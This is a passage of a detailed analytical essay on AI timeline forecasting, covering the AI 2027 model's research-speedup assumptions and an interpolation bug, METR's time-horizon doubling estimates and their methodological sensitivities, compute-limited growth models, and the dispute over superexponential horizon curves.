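Titotal ran the original benchmarks-and-gaps model with Lifland's settings, once with research speedups and once without. Removing the speedups left the peak in the same place and moved the median about four years later. Titotal suspected that the estimated gaps held the peak in place. That is plausible, because the earliest runs are those that sampled short gaps, and removing the speedup delays a run with only a year of work left far less than it can delay a run with ten years left. The halving of the pace around 2029 probably adds to the effect, since it spreads out the later runs and leaves the early ones bunched together.

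Johnson and another commenter had already disagreed about the size of this effect in a discussion with Lifland. The commenter doubted that research speedups on the way to the superhuman coder made a huge difference to the result. Johnson, who had just talked through the models with Lifland, cited the comment to him as evidence that even an engaged reader did not appreciate how dominant the speedups were.

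Before seeing the result, the commenter predicted that the speedups would bring the superhuman coder forward by a factor of about 1.5, so removing them would move Lifland's median from about the start of 2029 to about the start of 2031. The commenter then ran the code, reported a median of March 2031, and considered the prediction confirmed.

Johnson was not satisfied, and said that other parameters contained further speedups, such as the doubling time at RE-Bench saturation, which the forecasters had set shorter than the current one. He also posted charts of the simpler time-horizon model without the superexponential curve, with and without speedups, and said the speedups very strongly determined the result. Lifland doubted that the doubling time changed the outcome much, because most of the wait in the benchmarks-and-gaps model comes from other parts of the model. He asked whether Johnson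 objected to the result depending so much on speedups or to the write-up not saying so clearly, and offered to make the important parameters easier to see.

The commenter and Johnson disagreed about whether two years is a lot, not about the March 2031 result. A factor of 1.5 is modest for a reader who wants to know whether superhuman coders will arrive this decade or several decades from now. But the forecast had become famous for the year 2027, and the same factor determines whether that year is near the distribution's middle or well before it.

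Titotal's estimate of four years and the commenter's of two and a quarter are harder to reconcile, because both runs appear to use the same model and forecaster's settings. The 2029 slowdown may explain the difference. It doubles the length of any remaining work, so it matters most in runs with no speedup. If the two runs handled it differently, their medians could easily differ by this much. Until someone repeats both runs with the same settings, two to four years is the best available estimate of what the speedups contributed to the original benchmarks-and-gaps model.

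### The interpolation bug

The research speedup starts at 1.1 and ends, in Lifland's central case, at 8.5. A multiplier of 1.1 means that algorithms improve 10% faster than they otherwise would, so the gain from AI is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end. Lifland meant to let this gain grow exponentially along the path and then add the 1 back. The program let the whole multiplier grow exponentially instead. With x as the share of the path covered, the two versions are:

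- intended: a(x) = 1 + 0.1 × 75^x
- as programmed: a(x) = 1.1 × 7.73^x

The intended and actual multipliers agree at both ends and differ in between. Halfway along, the multiplier should have been 1.87 but was 3.06. Better algorithms account for half of all progress, so AI as a whole was advancing 2.03 times as fast as in 2024 at that point, instead of the intended 1.43 times.

The same integral as before gives the fraction of the unassisted wait that remains. For the intended version it is

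∫ 2 / (1 + a(x)) dx, from x = 0 to 1, = 1 − ln(4.75 / 1.05) / ln 75 = 0.65

where 1.05 and 4.75 are the overall pace at the start and at the end. The program's version came to 0.52. Lifland's runs were therefore skipping 48% of the wait when they should have skipped 35%. For Jurkovic, whose final speedup is 5.5, the remaining fraction rises from 60% to 70%.

The correction adds ten months to Lifland's central paths if growth is exponential and five if it is superexponential. In the full simulation, it moved the time-horizon method's median by about nine months.

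Fixing the bug also changes which assumptions matter most. In the hand calculation with the program's version, removing superexponential growth and removing the research speedup delay the forecast by about the same amount. With the corrected version, removing superexponential growth delays it by 24 months and removing the speedup delays it by 14. Under exponential growth, varying the final speedup across Lifland's interval now shifts the date by 24 months instead of 32, while the required horizon shifts it by 40 instead of 33 and the doubling time by 69 instead of 55. The speedup looked about as important as the required horizon in the April program partly because of the error.

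Lifland's ablations in May did not reveal the bug. They switched the speedup off and on while the bug was still in the code, which can be done whether or not the speedup is calculated correctly. Such tests rank a model's assumptions by influence, but they can't show that the model calculates what its builders intended or that an influential assumption is true.

Titotal found the problem by running the model backwards. If its formula for the speedup holds from 2025 onwards, it should also give sensible values for earlier years. For 2022 it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that algorithms were improving much more slowly than with no AI at all. Jurkovic himself estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Titotal concluded that the equation was bad, and the forecasters traced the implausible values to the missing subtraction. The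 intended formula never gives a multiplier below 1, however far back it is run. When the forecasters compared its results with six people's estimates of the speedup from earlier models, the results fell within the range of their uncertainty.

After the correction, the superexponential path fitted past time horizons better, and the exponential path fitted the earliest ones worse. The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes the superexponential path's good fit largely to luck, since nobody had checked the model against past data before publishing it, and treats the fit as weak evidence for that path.

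### The combined effect of the corrections

The May revision moved the median of Lifland's time-horizon model 18 months later, and fixing the bug moved it another nine, taking it from August 2027 to November 2029. About 22 of the 27 months came from changes to how the model turned research effort and AI assistance into progress, with 13 from diminishing returns and nine from the interpolation. Phasing in the superexponential curve added about five. The split is approximate because the changes interact, and it reflects which mistakes people happened to find. The corrected model still included the superexponential curve, and Lifland had come to think he should have given it more than 45%.

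The forecasters consider a revision of this size normal in a young field. They point to an earlier model of AI progress whose median moved by about a decade when someone corrected its inputs. They also stress that the corrected model still gives a substantial chance of an early date. With Lifland's parameters, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

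## How fast the time horizon doubles, and whether the rate will last

METR's published estimates of the doubling time range from a little under three months to almost seven, within the interval of 2.5 to 9 months that Lifland and Jurkovic used. The estimates all come from the same kind of data and differ mainly because their trend lines start in different years.

### The seven-month trend

METR's first attempt to measure the trend covered only about two years. Kwa and colleagues tested models released since 2023 on two existing sets of tasks. HCAST contains software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench contains AI research tasks that also appear in the benchmarks-and-gaps method. The horizon doubled about every six months, but the doubling time fell to about three months when the only two models from 2023 were excluded. The researchers concluded that a trend this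 sensitive to two data points could not support a forecast.

To extend the record back to older models, METR's researchers wrote 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. They used these to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which can do almost nothing on longer tasks. GPT-2 could not run in METR's agent software, so the researchers entered zeros for it on all the longer tasks. The combined suite has these 66 tasks, 97 from HCAST and 7 from RE-Bench.

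Across the 12 frontier models in the study, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so choosing between these two success rates hardly changes the doubling time.

The line fits six years of data closely, but it could be too shallow at the end. The horizon of o3 is further above the line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues used the six-year line for their central forecast, a one-month horizon in mid-2029. Using only the trend of 2024 and early 2025, they put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027. Changing the trend therefore moves the date by about two years, which is as wide as their 80% interval. They had little confidence in the faster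 trend because it was based on only seven frontier models.

### The choice of starting year

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, then re-estimated the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the results for three starting years. The table adds what each rate implies for two milestones.

| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | One month of work at 50% | Ten work-years at 80% |
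|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 | March 2033 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 | June 2029 |

(The last three columns are calculations from the doubling times on the new tasks, without research speedup. The one-month dates start from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. The ten-year dates start from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours reported for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.)

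Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half. The one-month horizon is five doublings away, so its forecast date moves 17 months earlier. Lifland's threshold of ten work-years is almost 13 doublings away, so its date moves nearly four years earlier.

Fitting the trend from 2019 uses the most data, but much of it comes from models built very differently from today's. Fitting from 2024 uses only recent models, but there are few of them, and METR gives no confidence interval for that estimate. Fitting from 2023 is a compromise, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time. The interval for the full record on the old tasks begins at 162 days, so growth since 2023 has probably been faster than the long-run average. These intervals don't show whether growth sped up once or is still accelerating.

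The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the new tasks shortened it by a fifth, from 165 to 131 days, although METR used mostly the same models for both estimates. On the new tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lowering the horizons of early models and raising those of later ones makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend. The estimate for the full record barely changed, but METR could not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and kept their old horizons.

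In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. The fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little flatter than the data warranted. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% beyond most of the data, and a flatter curve reaches it at a longer task length. For weak models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

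Lowering a horizon by a fifth removes about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at 89 days per doubling. The mistake also made the trend slightly too steep, because it raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The January doubling times predate the correction, so they are probably a little too short.

### Measuring near the top of the task suite

The most recent models matter most for estimating the current rate, but METR has the least data on them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours.

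Adding more long tasks narrowed the estimates. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was about 2 to 21 hours before the change and about 3 to 12 hours on the new tasks, so the upper bound is still about four times the lower. METR's note on the limitations of time horizons warns against reading anything into whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

METR's data also had few tasks in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, points out that the leading models had horizons of one to four hours during 2025, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. The topics of those tasks are public, so an AI company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, even without intending to.

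Reasonable choices of method can considerably change an estimate at the top of the range, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon when METR examined its method in March 2026.

| How METR calculates the horizon | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
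| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks whose descriptions are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors in the lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, oddly, a better record on very short tasks gives a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so even a few failures flatten the whole fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. METR also tried other curve shapes, most of which gave recent models 50% horizons up to 35% shorter and 80% horizons up to 100% longer.

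The drop in the row for public tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose tasks are all public. Opus 4.5 failed one of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt and made large gains on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

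Errors in the task lengths are the least certain part. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR recorded. To adjust for this, METR added more noise, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The adjustment lowers the horizon for Opus 4.6 by about a third, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

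Errors in the task lengths can change the slope of the trend line, because they don't move all the models' horizons together as an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would. In METR's test, such errors had no substantial effect on the 50% horizon of any model before Opus 4.5.

The effect on the trend is modest, though. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.6 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, the horizon doubled 7.6 times in 27 months, or once every 108 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest figure in the table, it doubled 6.5 times, or once every 127 days. That doubling time is 18% longer, whereas starting the trend in 2019 instead of 2024 more than doubles it.

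### The same models on other tasks

The rate also depends on the kind of task and on who judges its length. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. For models released in 2024, the doubling time was 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon rose from 6.4 to 39 minutes on METR's tasks, or 2.6 doublings, and from 50 seconds to 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, or almost six doublings.

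Much of the gap probably comes from the task lengths. SWE-bench Verified's task lengths are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would need after a few hours with the code. METR had people attempt four of the tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes, which the analysis had counted as about four minutes long. The attempts took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. When the lengths of easy tasks are underestimated, the weaker models' horizons are too, which makes later models appear to have improved faster than they did.

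Horizons also differ widely between fields. METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. It found similar exponential growth trends across fields, though work inside AI companies may be an exception. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to OpenAI's data, the 80% horizon on the company's real internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That comparison depends on how closely benchmark tasks resemble real work, which also affects how long a horizon a forecaster should require.

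### A curve that lets difficulty vary

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. On this assumption, going from 3 minutes to 30 makes a task harder by the same amount as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their simpler model is

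log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time people need, α is the AI's ability, and β is a steepness that all the AIs share. If f is a straight line, this is a version of METR's method. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any smooth curve that never falls.

Their second model gives each task its own difficulty, which f predicts only on average, and allows related tasks to be unusually hard or easy together. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, an AI would get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of the tasks, but it does so for 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent observations.

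The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AIs than a 3-minute one, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When Nguyen and Fithian tested the two models on groups of tasks held out from the fitting, both predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain in accuracy came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these AIs' revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, while the horizons of the strongest AIs barely change.

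Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also plotted the AIs' abilities, the α in the formula, on the scale of METR's chart, and the two sets of points almost coincided (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of growing ability even where it gets the horizons wrong. (Whether the data can rule out other growth curves is a separate dispute, which Jonas Moss took up in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.)

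The flat stretch matters for the doubling time because trends that start in 2023 or 2024 begin with models whose horizons fall within it. An AI slightly too weak for these tasks has a horizon of about 2 minutes, and a slightly stronger one has a horizon of about 30 minutes, nearly four doublings longer. A small difference in the earliest models' estimated ability can therefore change the number of doublings since then.

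The same problem could arise for tasks longer than those in METR's suite, where Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep following the straight line. If difficulty levels off somewhere between 30 hours and a month, the horizon could jump across that range with little gain in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the horizon would double more slowly even with steady gains in ability.

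METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the update, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. The fast rate is therefore best established for work that a program can check.

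### What has kept the horizon growing

Tasks that a program can check are also the easiest for companies to use in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of training, aimed at making models better at long sequences of actions, may explain the faster growth since 2024. They think more of this training is more likely to speed up the trend than to slow it. But they allow that the first gains may have been the easy ones, in which case growth would slow once companies run out of them.

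*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a response to the January revision, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. Companies can expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute while its share is small, but only about as fast once its share is large.

Kwa and colleagues estimate that training compute grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and the leading models of early 2025. They doubt that companies can repeat this increase within five years. They expect limits on compute to slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat, with better algorithms making up part of the difference.

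### If the horizon grows only as fast as compute

Whitfill and colleagues work out how large that slowdown could be. They divide a company's research compute into training compute, C, which produces the models, and experimental compute, E, which goes into finding better algorithms. A third quantity, A, measures how much good algorithms multiply the value of training compute. The horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is A times C:

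Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve according to an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β and λ are positive constants (this β is unrelated to the steepness of a success curve). More experimental compute makes algorithms improve faster, but each further 1% improvement gets harder as the algorithms get better.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so algorithms must grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If algorithms grow more slowly, the fraction rises and their growth speeds up. At recent rates of compute growth, the gap between their growth rate and the steady rate halves within months.

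Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute both grow in step with total research compute, then

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, which in this model is possible only if ε was also constant. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon, so the horizon takes twice as long to double. With the paper's estimates of 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, a tenfold increase in research compute multiplies the horizon by almost eight.

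Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family use essentially the same algorithms, so compute accounts for most of the difference between them. The horizon rises with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, across four orders of magnitude and with similar slopes for both families. A single slope explains 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattens somewhat at the highest levels of compute. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two families.

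They based future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that spending keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards. They also assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The one-month horizon is delayed by four years at 50% success and by seven years at 80%.

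The slowdown delays the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon because the 80% horizon is further behind, so more of its growth falls in the slow period. At any given time, the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, or 2.3 doublings behind. At seven months per doubling, it lags by 16 months. The slowdown adds another three years to the lag, bringing it to more than four, which implies that each doubling takes almost two years in the 2030s.

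If the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, because each doubling of the horizon needs a larger increase in compute than the last. With a curve that allows for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues treat their main results as a lower bound on the delays if returns to compute are falling, and as an upper bound if they are rising.

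### What the seven-year delay depends on

The equation for algorithms has no term for labour. The forecast therefore applies only if compute is the bottleneck, or until AIs begin improving the algorithms that produce better AIs without more compute, which is called a software-only singularity.

Adding human labour to the equation changes the result only slightly. The researchers used an estimate that labour accounts for two-thirds of the input to algorithmic progress at OpenAI and that the company's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. They found that halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

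AI labour could make a much bigger difference. With the same figures and a seven-month doubling time, research labour would have to grow about tenfold a year to offset the halving of compute growth. No company can hire that quickly, but one whose AIs do research might expand its effective workforce at that rate by running more copies of better agents. Those copies would also need compute. The calculation assumes that labour can substitute for experiments fairly easily. If researchers cannot make progress without running large experiments, extra AI labour would help much less and the delay would remain close to the original estimate.

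The model also depends on the horizon having grown at a constant rate up to 2025. If the doubling time fell from about 200 days to about 90 while compute kept growing at its old pace, then the horizon's growth is not simply proportional to compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in a November 2026 study of Anthropic that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, and it was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. This is also evidence against strict proportionality, but it is indirect, because it comes from one company and from an index of benchmarks instead of time horizons.

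METR also saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had no confidence in this conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it is little evidence for or against Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, in which the slowdown starts around 2028.

The effect of a slowdown at that point depends on how fast the horizon is doubling now. The 80% horizon, reported as 3.1 hours in May 2026, is 5.7 doublings short of one month of work. It would reach one month in autumn 2027 at 89 days per doubling, or in spring 2028 at 131 days, before slower growth in compute could have much effect. At 197 days, it would take until mid-2029 even without a slowdown, which would delay it further. Lifland's threshold of ten work-years is another seven doublings beyond one month. Even at 89 days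 per doubling, most of those seven would come after the start of 2028, so a compute slowdown could delay his milestone at any of the rates METR has measured.

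## Whether each doubling takes less time than the last

If the doubling time is constant, whether 89 days or 197, the trend on METR's chart is a straight line. In nearly half of its runs, the AI 2027 timelines model used an upward-curving line instead, and the dispute over the model centred on that curve.

In the superexponential curve, each doubling of task length requires less progress than the last. This is separate from the acceleration caused by AI speeding up research. The AI 2027 model applied research speedups to every run, so growth accelerated even in the runs it labelled exponential. Titotal found the label misleading, and the forecasters added a note that the growth is exponential only before the speedups.

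The later AI Futures Model separates the two effects by tying the horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the last. If d is 0.9 and the first doubling takes a tenfold increase, the second takes 10^0.9, or about eightfold, and the third takes 10^0.81, or about 6.5-fold. If d is 1, every doubling takes the same multiple and growth is exponential, as it is in the model by Whitfill and colleagues when ε stays constant.

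### An AI with no longest task

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated a plain exponential, but the same paper gives an argument for the upward curve. An AI that could do any task expert humans can do, however long, at least 80% of the time would have an infinite 80% horizon. A horizon that grows exponentially stays finite, so if a company ever builds such an AI, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

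Lifland develops this argument in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. He counts a success only if the AI finishes as quickly as a typical programmer at an AI company would and uses no more than a proportionate share of the company's compute. A longer task therefore comes with more time and more compute. For an AI that is better than people at planning and at catching its own mistakes, he sees three possibilities:

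- Its success rate rises with the length of the task, because it makes better use of the extra time. The 80% horizon is infinite.
- Its success rate falls with length but levels off above 80%. The horizon is again infinite.
- Its success rate drops below 80%, but only on extremely long tasks. The horizon is finite and enormous.

In April 2025, the forecasters left open whether a horizon could ever be infinite. By December, Lifland considered an infinite horizon substantially more likely than a finite one. He reached this view partly by imagining an AI company's programmers sped up 100 times. In the time allowed for one attempt, they could make 100. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and they can tell when they have succeeded, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^100. This exceeds 80% when p is above 1.6%. At a millionfold speedup, p only has to be above 1.6 in a million.

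The formula treats the attempts as independent, but repeated attempts by today's AIs are far from independent. If the programmers can't do a task at all, p is zero and working faster doesn't help. The thought experiment works better for Lifland's purpose, because he only needs tasks that some person has completed.

It is harder to establish when doublings would start to take less time. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, it could grow exponentially until shortly before that point, and a forecast depends only on growth up to the required horizon. Lifland accepts that a late, sudden change is conceivable, but he doesn't expect such an abrupt break, so his best guess is that the acceleration will be noticeable earlier. In its note on limitations, METR also calls the argument from infinite horizons a good one, but doesn't say when the acceleration would begin.

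### Whether long tasks share the same skills

The other main argument does address timing. The AI Futures Project argues that an AI needs more new skills to get from a horizon of one second to one day than from one year to 100,000 years, although both are increases of roughly 100,000-fold. Someone working on a project for years breaks it into parts, attempts one, and then moves on, tries again or revises the plan. This work uses the same few skills repeatedly: planning, choosing promising directions, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which an AI has to acquire piece by piece. Once an AI has the general skills, each further doubling should therefore be easier.

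The April 2025 forecast used this idea to support its assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasters guessed that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the 10% rate matches the guess but still depends on the forecasters' judgment.

Titotal doubted the judgment for people, and even more for language models. An amateur can do a week's programming by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience. Models learn from huge numbers of examples, but few exist for long projects. The AI Futures Project's own account of why AIs struggle with long tasks supports this objection. The project says companies train mainly on short tasks because they are cheap to run and easy to grade, and that practising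 a ten-hour video game a billion times would take ten billion hours.

The two sides also have opposite intuitions about how fast the horizon would grow once it is very long. Daniel Kokotajlo found it hard to imagine an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks but needs another two years of progress to complete 160-year ones. Titotal asked what would cause such fast improvement. With the April model's central values, the horizon goes from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks, without counting any research speedup. Compute, data and staff hardly change in five weeks, and algorithmic breakthroughs are unpredictable. A person who spends decades on a project learns while doing it. Titotal thought the equivalent for an AI would be new training, which takes longer than five weeks.

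This objection would be weaker if an AI could learn during a task, because then not every improvement would require a new model. But the AI would have to learn well enough to keep a very long project on course, and the forecast includes no separate estimate of when AIs will be able to do that.

### Several curves through the same points

Any curve that rises faster than an exponential is "superexponential", and titotal's main complaint was that the forecasters barely justified choosing one that becomes infinite at a fixed date. To show how much this choice matters, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 80% horizons.

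One was the AI 2027 curve. The best fit started from a horizon of 9.5 minutes and a doubling time of 4.6 months, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", also started from 9.5 minutes but let the number of doublings grow with the square of time:

log2(H / 9.5 minutes) = 2.17t + 0.1t²

Here H is the horizon and t is the number of years since spring 2025. The horizon doubles 2.17 times a year at the start, and this rate rises by 0.2 every year. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the horizon never becomes infinite.

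The two curves fit the past almost equally well. By 2030, the AI 2027 curve is infinite, while quadexp has reached only a few months. The AI 2027 curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 work-months in early 2028 and Lifland's threshold of ten work-years in late 2028 (both dates are calculated from titotal's parameters). Quadexp reaches the same thresholds in mid-2029 and mid-2031. Forecasters who agree that growth accelerates can therefore still disagree by more than two years about when Lifland's threshold will be reached.

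Later data have not helped to choose between the quadexp and AI 2027 curves. For May 2026, quadexp gives a horizon of about 50 minutes and the AI 2027 curve gives about 80 minutes. The reported horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours, longer than either, although METR had changed its task suite in the meantime.

Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust.

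| Curve | Story behind it | 1.5 work-months | Ten work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Recent growth is the right guide, and each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 | Jurkovic's central values, with research speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | Growth stepped up in 2024 and will stay at the new rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth has been speeding up gently all along | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
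| METR | The long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress follows an S-curve and levels off at ten hours | never | never |

Titotal endorsed none of them and chose the ten-hour ceiling arbitrarily. The first two have since failed, because the best reported 80% horizon in mid-2026 was about three hours and the lower of the two thresholds is 250 hours.

"New normal" most directly challenges the use of recent growth as evidence for a bend. The April write-up had cited the faster doubling since 2024 as support for superexponential growth. But if companies only began seriously training models as agents around then, growth could have shifted once from one exponential to a faster one. The speedup could also be temporary, as Kwa and colleagues allowed. Titotal also rejected an argument based on AI companies releasing models sooner after training than they used to. If older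 models waited longer for release, progress since then took more time than the chart shows, so correcting for the delay makes recent growth slower. The forecasters withdrew their argument about release delays.

### What the forecasters conceded

In a first reply in June 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo called their choice of curve fairly arbitrary, although they found quadexp less plausible. The December *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded that their thinking on superexponential growth had been underdeveloped and badly presented, and that a footnote's argument for it was flawed. It also accepted that many curves fit the data and that the recent speedup is not strong evidence for superexponential growth. But the forecasters now thought they should have given such growth a probability above their original 45%, because they had become more convinced by the arguments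 from infinite horizons and shared skills.

The increase in weight therefore came almost entirely from reasoning about future AIs rather than from measurements. The forecasters acknowledged this. They gave little weight even to the fact that the past data look slightly superexponential, because the data come from a single noisy trend that joins three different sets of tasks.

Lifland also tested the curve against his own experience of programming. He estimated how hard it would be to extend the horizon at different lengths, then worked out what his estimates implied for d. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 0.7. If d is 0.7, the step from one to four years takes about an eighth as much progress as the step from one to four weeks.

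By these estimates, the AI 2027 curve is too steep at short horizons and too shallow at long ones. Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin at horizons between weeks and months. He tried other formulas but found none that matched his estimates better and was about as simple, so the new model uses the old form with a median d of 0.92. He rejected 0.7 for the whole curve because it fits past data poorly and seems too aggressive compared with other trends.

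His estimates are, as he says, rough intuitions. If they are right, METR's measurements so far mainly cover the range where the bend is weak, so a straight line up to now is only weak evidence against his view. In that case, a bend already visible in data from 2024 and 2025 would also have a different cause from the one he expects to matter most.

### What a horizon measures

Part of the disagreement is about what a very long horizon means. Lifland and his colleagues define a task's length relative to humans, as the time it takes the people who complete it. On this definition, an AI has an infinite horizon if it can do everything people can do, at the required success rate and speed. Others think of length as intrinsic difficulty, something like the number of steps in a task. An infinite horizon then makes no sense, because some tasks will have too many steps for any AI, however capable.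 Titotal read "infinite horizon" in this second sense, as a task that a person could finish only with infinite time.

Readers made similar objections when the AI Futures Project published its new model. One, a physicist, called superexponential growth "unphysical" and argued that even a godlike AI would be a finite system with a finite horizon. Moving a one-kilogram block one metre takes a person a certain amount of time, the physicist reasoned, so an AI that could do such tasks of unlimited length would need unlimited energy. The physicist added that chess engines have been superhuman for years but can't solve infinitely long puzzles, and doubted that superhuman ability requires a very long horizon. On this argument, a programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does ten years of it, so an AI that is reliable on ten-year tasks already exceeds what one person can achieve.

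The forecasters agreed that exponentials are generally much more common, but defended the curve for METR's trend with a simple model. A person's performance on a task rises in a straight line with the time spent on it, and so does an AI's. The AI starts higher, because it knows more, but improves more slowly. The person overtakes it after a time

t = (a0 − h0) / (h − a)

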